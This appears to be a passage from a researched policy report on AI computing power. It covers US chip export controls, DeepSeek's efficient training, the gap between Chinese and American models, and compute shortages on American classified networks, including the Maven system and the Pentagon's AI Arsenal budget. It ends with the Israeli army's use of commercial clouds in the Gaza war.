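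The remote access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s), at one site or across linked sites, to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Data centres that already provide this much must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm considers some of the government's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal open to dispute.

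Congress may tighten the controls again. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed further chip restrictions in early December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). The annual defence bill that a senior House Republican released on 8 December included chip measures (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

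### What DeepSeek did with 2,048 chips

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800 chips, or about eight weeks for the whole cluster. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, training cost $5.6 million. Meta had used 30.8 million chip-hours to train its largest Llama 3 model, which scored almost the same on a broad set of exam questions (88.6 per cent, compared with 88.5 for V3).

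Most of the saving came from doing less arithmetic per token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as much. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, which works out to about 340 trillion useful operations a second per chip. Meta got more than that with Llama 3, so DeepSeek's advantage did not come from getting more computation per second out of each chip.

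Several other choices saved memory or made up for the H800's slow links:

- DeepSeek did most multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit numbers and double the chip's peak speed. In test runs this changed the loss by less than 0.25 per cent.
- Each token could use parameters on at most four servers, and the chips exchanged data while they were calculating, so that they spent less time waiting.
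- V3 stores a compressed form of its intermediate results. At one byte per number, a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up about 0.28 gigabytes, compared with 1.3 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

V3 still needs a lot of memory to run. Its parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so an operator needs at least nine 80-gigabyte chips to hold them.

DeepSeek's report states that the $5.6 million for V3's final training run leaves out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of serving users, and it is based on rental prices for chips that DeepSeek says it owned. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek has not confirmed this estimate. If it is roughly right, the final run used about 4 per cent of the chips DeepSeek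 had access to.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. He guessed that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result: up to twice as much because of less efficient training methods, and up to twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. In its late 2025 report on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek still attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less computing power for training.

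*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) cites DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model built on V3, as evidence that companies can reach the state of the art on chips that comply with export rules. This evidence is weaker than it looks because V3 was trained on H800s, which complied only until late 2023 and matched the H100 in the features that matter most for training, except for slower links between chips. V3 therefore shows how well good engineers coped with slow links, but it is much weaker evidence about training on H20s or without any recent Nvidia chips.

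### How far behind Chinese models are

According to Epoch AI, every model that has led its index of general capabilities since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Many leading open models are Chinese, so the four-month lag of open models behind closed ones in 2026 indirectly measures the gap between the two countries.

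The data on open models can also support a longer estimate of the lag. Epoch AI found that the average gap between open and closed models was 8 points on the index, and that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months. This estimate and the shorter one can both be right if the leading models had recently improved faster than the long-run trend.

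Results on other tests are more uneven. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a performance gap of only 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models and described it as near parity (Caixin Global, 2026). But a small percentage gap can represent months of progress. The leading score on Epoch AI's index was about 152 at the end of 2025, so a 2.7 per cent gap on that scale would be about 4 points, or three and a half months.

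In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the commentator scaling01 (2026). British and American government institutes then tested its ability to attack computer systems (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The government test deserves more weight because a developer chooses which of its own results to publish, though the test covers only one skill.

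Moonshot's next model closed much of that gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June on three new simulated networks, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Neither model completed the hardest network. In July, AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on such tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, it found that the gap was about the same as in July.

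A lag of four to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate for late 2026. With training compute growing fivefold a year, this lag would correspond to a 1.7- to 2.6-fold difference in compute if nothing else differed. Chinese companies' disadvantage in compute is probably larger. The United States has received about 2.6 times as much AI compute since 2022 as all other countries together. National totals are weak evidence about any one training run, but Chinese models seem somewhat better than one would expect from the hardware alone.

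The lag may grow. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 article in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas Nvidia chips. A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one a year. The slower schedule alone would therefore add about three months to the average lag, unless smaller updates filled the interval. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) likewise suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

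### Why the gap is not wider

Efficient methods explain part of the Chinese companies' success, but they cannot easily explain a narrowing gap with American companies. DeepSeek published its methods, and American companies with more chips can use them too. Developing new methods also takes experiments, which require compute.

Chips outside China probably contributed more to the largest recent models. In July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and copying from American models to build K3, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Nvidia had a commercial interest in looser controls, and the administration was defending its own policy. In early November Moonshot was reportedly looking to rent Nvidia chips in Europe, which the law did not yet restrict (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European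 neoclouds*).

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total also reached China itself despite the controls. At New Carlisle's 1.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, that would be about 940,000 H100 equivalents, though the conversion is rough because newer chips do more per watt. If that many chips got through, the natural experiment would be much less informative, because the restricted group would have had far more of the restricted hardware than the rules allowed.

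Huawei makes the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Its Ascend 910C joins two logic dies and performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly four-fifths of the H100's speed, with similar memory bandwidth. Huawei compensates by linking 384 of these chips in its CloudMatrix system. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that this system outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack by about two-thirds but draws nearly four times as much electricity. China can build power plants faster than it can obtain advanced chips, so this trade-off may suit it.

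Production is the greater difficulty. Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and the 2024 rule restricted their supply of high-bandwidth memory. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In 16-bit arithmetic, these would equal about 160,000 H100s, or about a quarter of the capacity of the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in late 2026. Software is another obstacle. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips and had returned to Nvidia's for training, while keeping Huawei's for inference. According to James, Chinese-made chips nevertheless led the home market by August 2026, partly because better ones were hard to import.

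Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can replace some of the compute used for training. A developer can teach a model to reason well by having it attempt problems many times and rewarding the successful attempts, but this requires a great deal of inference. Training it on worked answers from a model already trained this way takes much less compute. DeepSeek compared the two methods on the same 32-billion-parameter model in its report on R1. The model solved 47 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems after thousands of steps of trial and error, and 73 per cent when trained instead on answers from the much larger R1.

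DeepSeek was copying its own model in that experiment. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique.

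Distillation alone would tend to leave Chinese models a few months behind, because companies can't train on a model's outputs until that model exists. The observed lag is consistent with this, but also with a moderate chip shortage. Distillation also doesn't relieve a shortage of inference chips. The remote access rule may help distinguish these explanations. If rented chips have mattered most, Chinese releases should slow during 2027 even where companies can still use American models' outputs.

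### From companies to the army

A shortage at DeepSeek or Moonshot does not necessarily mean a shortage in the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The public evidence on the PLA's hardware comes mainly from purchase records, and the orders in them are small. For *Silicon Twist* (2022), Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu of CSET searched thousands of records from 2020 and identified 97 AI chips. American companies had designed nearly all of them, and the search found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips.

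After the controls began, sellers were evidently still able to find a few restricted chips for military customers. Reuters reviewed Chinese tenders in January 2024 and found that the Harbin Institute of Technology, a university under American sanctions for its military ties, had bought six Nvidia A100s in May 2023 to train a deep learning model. A PLA unit in Wuxi had sought three A100s and one H100.

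Later records also show interest in language models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen PLA tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek's models. Patent applications from military-linked universities cited both Nvidia's A100 and Huawei's Ascend chips. But a tender that names a model does not show how many people use it, and the PLA has no reason to publish its most sensitive purchases. The records are good evidence that military bodies bought some American chips, but not of how many they have.

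Gupta and Reddie argue that many weapons need few chips. They cite small models on Ukrainian drones and Zhousidun, a Chinese-made set of images for training software to find radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. An army can train this kind of detector on a few ordinary GPUs. If such systems are Washington's main concern, limits on large clusters do little to address it.

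The argument does not apply to widespread use of large language models. Suppose 100,000 officers and analysts each ran an agent that wrote 30 tokens a second, or 3 million in total. By Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, the agents would need about 500 chips if they handled short requests of 8,000 tokens. They would need about 20,000 chips, equivalent to some 50,000 H100s, if they worked with 128,000 tokens of reports and message logs. An army with only the chips in the public records could run a few copies of V3 at most.

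China as a whole has at least 50,000 H100 equivalents, and the government could give the PLA priority over companies. That number is about 5 per cent of the restricted computing power that SemiAnalysis' estimate implies had reached China. The PLA can also download open models such as V3 or K3. But it cannot safely send military secrets to a rented data centre in Malaysia or Europe, so the chips for secret work have to be inside China. H200s need Beijing's permission to enter the country, and Huawei's output is limited.

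## American military and intelligence networks in 2026

American agencies, like the PLA, have to keep their secret data on machines in approved buildings. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, yet in May 2026 its spy agencies could not run the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. That month the Pentagon's AI chief also called compute a bottleneck for the armed forces. But a single rack of new chips could have handled the average load of the language-model work he reported from the war with Iran. The agencies mainly lacked secure buildings with enough power and cooling for such racks. The Pentagon planned to build more of these buildings, but the plan depended on a budget bill that Congress seemed unlikely to pass.

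### Why classified networks fall behind

The government runs its classified networks from separate data centres with stricter security. Intelligence agencies run most of their classified AI models on networks that Amazon Web Services (AWS) operates, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a reprinted New York Times article from May 2026. AWS has far more chips in its commercial data centres but cannot quickly convert these centres to classified work.

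A classified data centre needs accreditation as a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), which means that security officials have checked its protection against intrusion and eavesdropping. The computer system inside needs an authority to operate, in which an official formally accepts its security risks, and an authority to connect to the network. Even if the building is finished and the chips are installed, analysts cannot use them until these approvals come through.

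Newer chips also need buildings with more power and cooling. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip combines a general-purpose processor with two Blackwell AI chips, and one rack holds up to 72 of the AI chips. Seventy-two H100s, at 700 watts each, would give off about 50 kilowatts of heat, and Blackwell chips draw more power than H100s. Fans can't easily remove that much heat from one rack, so the racks need liquid cooling. An older classified data centre may have the floor space for them but lack the pipes and the electricity supply.

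Federal agencies plan their budgets about two years ahead. Officials would have had to request liquid-cooled buildings before Nvidia began selling the chips in quantity, when few experts expected models to need so much compute. They did not set aside enough money, which led to the shortage of 2026.

Commercial companies can plan later and build faster than the Pentagon. The largest commercial sites go from empty land to operation in almost two years, while the Pentagon has been used to waiting three to five years for new infrastructure. If the world's stock of AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, an agency that ordered enough chips for a certain share of it would need about 46 times as much compute four years later to have the same share.

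### The shortage of Grace Blackwell chips

The shortage kept the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT, which required Grace Blackwell chips. They could still use older models on the classified networks. The agencies value language models particularly for finding important messages that analysts missed in intercepted communications.

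Memory is a plausible reason the new models needed new chips. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, while a rack of 72 B300s has about 20,700, and fast links connect all 72 chips. OpenAI could probably have adapted its models to older servers, but the models would have run more slowly and adapting them would have taken engineers' time. Anthropic's Mythos model ran more efficiently on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation.

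That difference affected which company the NSA could use. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful use". But to work around the chip shortage, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles authorised the NSA to keep using Anthropic's model. The government was also completing a classified contract that omitted the disputed phrase and barred using the model on Americans' data.

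To get the newest version of ChatGPT, the NSA needed both more chips and a separate agreement with OpenAI, whose contract with the Pentagon did not cover the agency. Analysts could have taken some problems to unclassified networks, which use ordinary commercial data centres, but former intelligence officials warned that this could expose secrets.

The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips and expand the infrastructure that supports them, but Congress still had to agree to the spending. The administration was also moving $800 million from other purposes to get some capacity sooner. At the cost of Amazon's New Carlisle campus, about $50,000 per H100 equivalent, $9 billion would pay for 180,000 H100 equivalents and $800 million for 16,000. Secure buildings cost more than commercial ones, so the money would buy fewer than that.

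The request was slightly less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the agencies would face a significant delay even if the request were approved immediately, because AWS and other companies would first have to build the data centres. Amazon announced a $50 billion expansion of its government cloud in 2025.

Much of this account comes from unnamed current and former officials. A White House spokesman called it "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but declined to discuss the shortage. The Pentagon's budget documents describe a similar problem in the armed forces, which makes the account more credible.

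### Maven in the Iran war

The American war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines drone video, intercepted signals and other data and helps staff choose targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage automatically. At that time, some analysts watched video for sixteen hours a day.

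At a technology conference in May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said American forces had used Maven in strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. Its AI agents had processed 894 million tokens a day. Stanley said that "compute is a bottleneck" and that his greatest fear was failing to keep up with demand from the troops.

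*Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), submitted to a House subcommittee, reports that Maven's number of users had quadrupled and its daily AI data use had risen eightfold. That suggests the average user was doing about twice as much with the system as before. Maven had more than 50,000 users, with hundreds working in shared data at the same time. Stanley also credited it with cutting the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. He published no measurements that would let outsiders check this claim or separate Maven's contribution from other changes.

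894 million tokens a day is about 10,300 a second. Epoch AI's figures for the open model Kimi K2.6 give a rough idea of the hardware this requires. The table assumes that Maven's models are about as demanding to run as Kimi K2.6, that all the tokens are output in answers of 1,000 tokens, and that they are spread evenly over the day. It also assumes that the GB200 and GB300 chips are at one site and kept busy.

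| Input per request | Output per chip | Chips needed for 10,300 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | about 5,900 tokens a second | 2 |
| 25,000 tokens | about 1,800 tokens a second | 6 |
| 128,000 tokens | about 150 tokens a second | 70 |

One 72-chip rack is enough for even the highest estimate. In practice, the minimum would be two chips, since Kimi K2.6's parameters take up about 500 gigabytes and two B300s have 576 gigabytes of memory.

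Older hardware could also handle this average load with a smaller model. One H100 can hold the 70-billion-parameter example model and seven conversations of 8,000 tokens. The chip takes about 24 milliseconds to read the parameters and the saved results and add one token to each conversation. It therefore produces about 300 tokens a second, so 35 H100s could handle Maven's average load.

The cost would also be small by commercial standards. At the $30 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5 in May, 894 million tokens would cost about $27,000. Use at that level every day for the 38 days would cost about $1 million. About 90 Apple engineers, each spending the reported maximum of $300 a day on tokens, would spend as much in a day.

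Given these figures, processing the average volume of text probably did not require all the chips available to the American government. Stanley was also talking largely about future growth. Part of his job was to seek money for more compute, so he had a reason to stress that it might run out. His warning may still be right, because an average for one system leaves out several large demands for compute.

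### What the estimate leaves out

Military staff do more work at some hours of the day than at others. If half of the day's tokens were needed in two busy hours, the system would have to produce about 62,000 tokens a second, which would take some 420 chips with the longest inputs. A commercial cloud can let other customers use those chips for the rest of the day, but on a classified network most of them would sit idle unless the agencies had other work to run.

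Stanley did not specify whether the 894 million tokens included those the models read. If they did, the estimate is too high, since agents usually read much more than they write. With 25,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, only about 34 million tokens a day would be output, and a single chip's worth of computing would be enough. If he counted only output, the table already accounts for the input.

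The figure covers "agentic workflows" and may leave out the image-recognition models that search drone video and satellite pictures. Those models process new footage continuously, even when nobody is querying them. The computing power they need depends on the number of cameras, their resolution and the number of frames examined per second, none of which appears in the public figures.

Maven's language models may also need more compute than Kimi K2.6. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that Palantir had built Anthropic's Claude into Maven. Anthropic does not publish Claude's size. A model that needed ten times as much hardware per token would raise the highest estimate from 70 chips to 700.

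Using separate networks raises the minimum number of chips the military needs, because a secret network and a top-secret one cannot freely share chips, and each needs its own copy of every model. If the Pentagon wanted five models on both networks, with a backup site for each network, it would need 20 installations. At one 72-chip rack per installation, that would take 1,440 chips, even if most of them were lightly used.

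The largest uncertainty is how much each person will use. Stanley aims to extend this kind of AI to more than three million people in the department. The table still uses 128,000-token inputs, and its chip and building costs come from New Carlisle.

| Level of use | Output tokens a second | Chips | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven's average during the war | 10,300 | 70 | $9 million |
| Three million people at Maven's average per user | 620,000 | 4,200 | $530 million |
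| 100,000 analysts, each with an agent always writing 30 tokens a second | 3 million | 20,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Three million people, each with such an agent | 90 million | 610,000 | $77 billion |

The second and fourth rows cover the same number of people, but their costs differ by a factor of about 145. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to how much compute the Pentagon needs. A plan costing tens of billions of dollars makes sense if agents will work around the clock for a large part of the force, or if the department intends to train its own large models.

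User numbers are also a poor measure of activity on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 and had over 1.2 million users by May 2026. *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era*, an essay published by the Center for a New American Security in August 2026, puts the number at 1.7 million, more than 42 per cent of the defence workforce. These users had created 100,000 custom agents and processed over 11 million documents, an average of only six or seven documents each.

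GenAI.mil also got new models quickly. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the Pentagon and the public on the same day, 19 May. That month, the spy agencies were still waiting for hardware that could run the newest ChatGPT. This contrast supports the view that America's shortage was largely at classified sites.

### The AI Arsenal plan

In response, the Pentagon plans to build data centres in three sizes under a plan called AI Arsenal, which Stanley described to Congress in May. The last column gives the rough size of each in H100 equivalents, assuming 1.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, as at New Carlisle.

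| Tier | Power | Purpose | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. National centres | 100 megawatts or more | Training large models on classified data | 63,000 or more |
| 2. Regional centres | 10 megawatts or more | Adapting models to a region and serving its commands | 6,300 or more |
| 3. Mobile units | Up to 1 megawatt | Analysing video and signals near the fighting | Up to 630 |

The national centres would share sites with new power plants on military bases. The regional centres would, for example, teach a model to recognise equipment used in the Pacific or to understand Middle Eastern dialects in intercepted calls. The mobile units would keep working without an outside connection. Stanley mentioned carrying them on trucks, trains and ships, and even in backpacks, though a backpack could hold only enough chips to draw a tiny fraction of a megawatt. One full-size mobile unit could handle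 more than three times Maven's average load.

A national centre of the minimum size would take too long to train the "largest, most complex" models that Stanley hoped it would produce. Training GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With 63,000 H100 equivalents, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the same run would last more than 14 months. The compute used in commercial training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, so the resulting model would be well behind the leading ones by then. The centre could adapt existing models to secret data, which takes far less compute, and could run agents for the 100,000 analysts in the table above.

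The request for AI Arsenal itself is $29.5 billion. The Department of War (the administration's new name for the Department of Defense) says in its *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) that the money would replace "scattered clusters" of GPUs with a planned system. It would pay for hardened, SCIF-accredited data centres at several sites and their first chips. At New Carlisle's costs, $29.5 billion would buy about 590,000 H100 equivalents with more than 900 megawatts of power. That is five-sixths of the New Carlisle campus, before adding the costs of security and of spreading the hardware over several sites.

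The estimates suggest that the department had not arranged to replace those chips regularly. AI Arsenal falls under a budget line for major equipment, and planned regular spending on that whole line totals only about $1.2 billion from 2028 to 2031. Nvidia typically releases a new chip every year. Without further special funding, the new data centres could fall behind as the old ones did.

### Three figures for one request

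Press reports and law firms have put the cost of the Pentagon's AI infrastructure at $4.2 billion, $29.5 billion or $46 billion, and all three figures come from the same budget request. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists the parts of the Sovereign AI Infrastructure programme.

| Budget line | Amount |
|---|---|
| Equipment, Office of the Secretary (AI Arsenal) | $29.5 billion |
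| Equipment, Defense Information Systems Agency | $4.2 billion |
| Operations, Defense Information Systems Agency | $12.3 billion |
| Total | $46.0 billion |

The Defense Information Systems Agency runs many of the military's networks. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* presented the agency's equipment budget as if it were the budget for the whole programme. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* covered the budget line for the Office of the Secretary. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* gave the programme's full $46 billion and described it as a multi-year investment.

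Part of the $12.3 billion for operations may be meant for renting data centres from contractors, which matters to the argument over who should own them. Operating funds typically pay for services, staff and running costs, and the overview includes some data centres that contractors would own and run.

### Where the money stood in December 2026

Congress normally funds the armed forces through annual spending bills. The department instead put the entire $46 billion for AI Arsenal into a separate $350 billion request that depends on budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending with a simple majority. The regular budget request included no money for AI Arsenal, so the plan would have had no requested funding if the reconciliation bill failed.

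In June, Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that senators in charge of defence spending doubted another reconciliation bill would pass. On 19 November, Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quoted Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, as saying that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". Rogers thought a much smaller one might still cover the gap that operations in Iran and Venezuela had left in the defence budget. After Democrats won the November elections, Republicans had only until early January to pass such a bill without Democratic support.

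The Senate's regular defence bill could fund at most part of the plan. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, the bill moves nearly $69 billion of the special request into ordinary funding. The committee provides $40.6 billion for multi-year munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence programme and $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter. If all of this came out of the $69 billion, about $13 billion would remain for everything else, less than half of the $29.5 billion for AI Arsenal.

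Golden Dome relied on the same special bill for nearly all its money. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that the committee considered this reliance a threat to the programme's success. The same reasoning applies to AI Arsenal, which in early December 2026 was still a request without assured funding.

Some construction can go ahead without that money. In March the Army chose companies to build commercial data centres at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, DefenseScoop reported. The Army leases them the land, so private investors rather than Congress pay for the buildings. A commercial data centre on a base still needs security approval before it can handle secret data. The department was also already working with companies to use existing capacity, Stanley told Congress.

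### Strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Early in the war, Iran attacked commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones and missiles. By 3 March, drones had hit three AWS facilities. This was probably the first publicly confirmed combat strike on a very large data centre run by an American company, according to DefenseScoop.

Stanley cited the strikes as a reason to build more infrastructure, and they also affect where to put it. One large centre is cheaper to run than many small ones and can train larger models, but one successful attack could disable much of the system. The mobile units would be easier to move and replace. The regional centres are harder to protect because the Pentagon wants some of them overseas, near the commands they serve, which may put them within range of enemy missiles.

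*Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) quotes the retired Air Force general David Deptula, who warns that a shortfall in storage and computing capacity "could be catastrophic". The Iran war gives only limited support for this. American forces struck thousands of targets after the attacks on AWS, so losing some commercial facilities in the region evidently did not stop them. An enemy that could reach the classified data centres would do more damage, because secret work can move only to other approved sites.

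### Money, approvals and staff

More chips would help only where compute is the limiting factor. The Iran war also used up money for software. Adam Lackey explains in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (2026) that commands buy most of their AI software with money from the operations and maintenance budget, which also pays for training, repairs and flying hours. In May, the Pentagon put the cost of the war at $29 billion and acknowledged that the figure was incomplete. The Navy was already cutting exercises and flight hours.

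In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, including $67.1 billion for defence. The request included $17.3 billion for operating costs but no dedicated money for AI software. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands, and acknowledges the company's interest in such funding. Still, the pressure on the operations budget is real, and it can limit the use of AI even where chips are available, because commands that cannot afford the software will not generate the tokens that a new data centre could serve.

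Security approvals and contracts can also delay a model after the chips are in place. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to provide AI on its secret and most highly classified networks, and it added Oracle later that day. Some of the eight were still negotiating details, and the announcement did not specify when their models would be available. Stanley named two security approvals, authority to operate and authority to connect, as obstacles alongside computing capacity.

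People also have to learn to use the systems. GenAI.mil had trained more than 30,000 people by May, about one for every 40 users. Project Maven's history suggests that software and working methods matter as much as the model. Maven's image recognition worked, but analysts had to switch between eight unconnected screens and copy results into presentations. The Maven team then placed engineers with military units to rebuild the tools around the units' work. A shortage of such engineers would slow adoption even if compute were unlimited.

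Different users reach different limits first. The CIA lacked the chips to run the newest ChatGPT, while the NSA lacked both the chips and a contract with OpenAI. A command short of operations funds may have to give up software that existing chips could run. There is little public evidence of a hardware shortage for the 1.7 million users of GenAI.mil, whose work can run in commercial data centres.

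### Who should own the data centres

The Pentagon wants the government to own much of its new computing capacity. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that this would "maximize federal buying power" and give the military a strategic advantage. The Department of War argues that its current practice of buying separate GPU clusters as needed is inefficient and unaffordable. Ownership would also guarantee access when commercial customers are competing for chips, as they were in 2026.

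The dispute with Anthropic gave officials another reason to want control. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in March that he had worried that the company's software might stop working or refuse a request during a war. Owning data centres would solve only part of that problem. A company could still decline to supply a new model or restrict its use by contract, unless the government chose an open model or trained its own.

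Joshua Marcuse, who wrote the CNAS essay, argues for the opposite approach, in which the Pentagon would move away from separate government clouds and develop secure ways to use ordinary commercial infrastructure. He argues that government sites take years to build and compete with the civilian economy for chips and electricity. Marcuse is director of defence strategy at Google Public Sector, which sells cloud services and AI to the government and helped build GenAI.mil, so his employer would benefit from this policy.

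His strongest practical point is that a commercial operator can use its chips more efficiently by keeping them busy with many customers' work. If the Pentagon builds a classified centre large enough for the busy hours in the earlier example, the centre will run at a sixth of its capacity on average. Sharing it among several agencies would reduce the waste, and the department's plan for joint infrastructure is partly an attempt to do this.

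Marcuse also claims that defence demand for tokens "vastly outstrips" even optimistic forecasts of government supply, but his essay gives no figures. Maven's 894 million tokens a day do not support the claim for current use, though it could become true if millions of staff ran agents all day. His argument that commercial infrastructure is much more resilient than government clouds alone also needs qualifying, because the data centres that Iran hit in the Gulf were commercial. A company with sites in many countries can move ordinary work elsewhere, but it can move classified work only to buildings the government has already approved.

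Secret data is the harder obstacle for Marcuse's proposal. The Pentagon would have to share machines with other customers and trust software and encryption, rather than physical separation, to protect its secrets. Until security officials accept that, commercial capacity can relieve the unclassified networks but not the shortage that the spy agencies reported. The Pentagon's plan already allows for some sites that contractors own and operate, alongside government-owned centres for the core. The contractors' sites could open sooner if companies already have suitable buildings, though each would still need accreditation before handling secret work.

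## The Israeli army and commercial clouds in the Gaza war

The Israeli army put some of its intelligence on commercial clouds, whereas the American agencies had to wait for approved buildings for their secret work. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the army's own servers could not handle the number of users, and it bought much more computing from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off part of that supply after finding evidence that an intelligence unit was breaking its terms of service. The army's shortage of computing power in the first weeks of the war seems to have been mostly in ordinary servers. For AI, the army probably valued the clouds mainly for their ready-made models and software.

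### The overload of October 2023

The best public account comes from Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded Mamram, the unit that provides data processing for the whole army. She spoke at a conference near Tel Aviv in July 2024, and the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine obtained a recording. According to Responsible Statecraft's *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*, a reprint of the +972 article, Mamram already ran an "operational cloud" on the army's own servers, with programs for marking targets, watching live drone video and directing fire. When the ground invasion began in late October 2023, the army added so many users that these systems became overloaded.

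Mamram switched on all the spare servers in the army's warehouses and set up another data centre, but still did not have enough capacity. Dembinsky said the army then had to "go outside, to the civilian world", where it could buy storage and processing without housing the machines. Yaron says in *IDF Computer Systems Targeted by Billions of Cyberattacks during War* that her unit spent the first weeks adding servers and regulating the use of resources.

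An unnamed security source told +972 that one intelligence system, which the army used to plan many attacks, crashed because it had "30 times more users". The source said a cloud customer could get ten more servers for a thousand dollars a month, or a thousand servers for a million dollars. These prices work out to $100 and $1,000 per server, so they are only illustrations. But a single H100 rented at $2 an hour costs $1,460 a month, more than either, so the source was evidently describing ordinary servers. Thousands of people opening maps, videos and databases can overload a network even if nobody is using deep learning.

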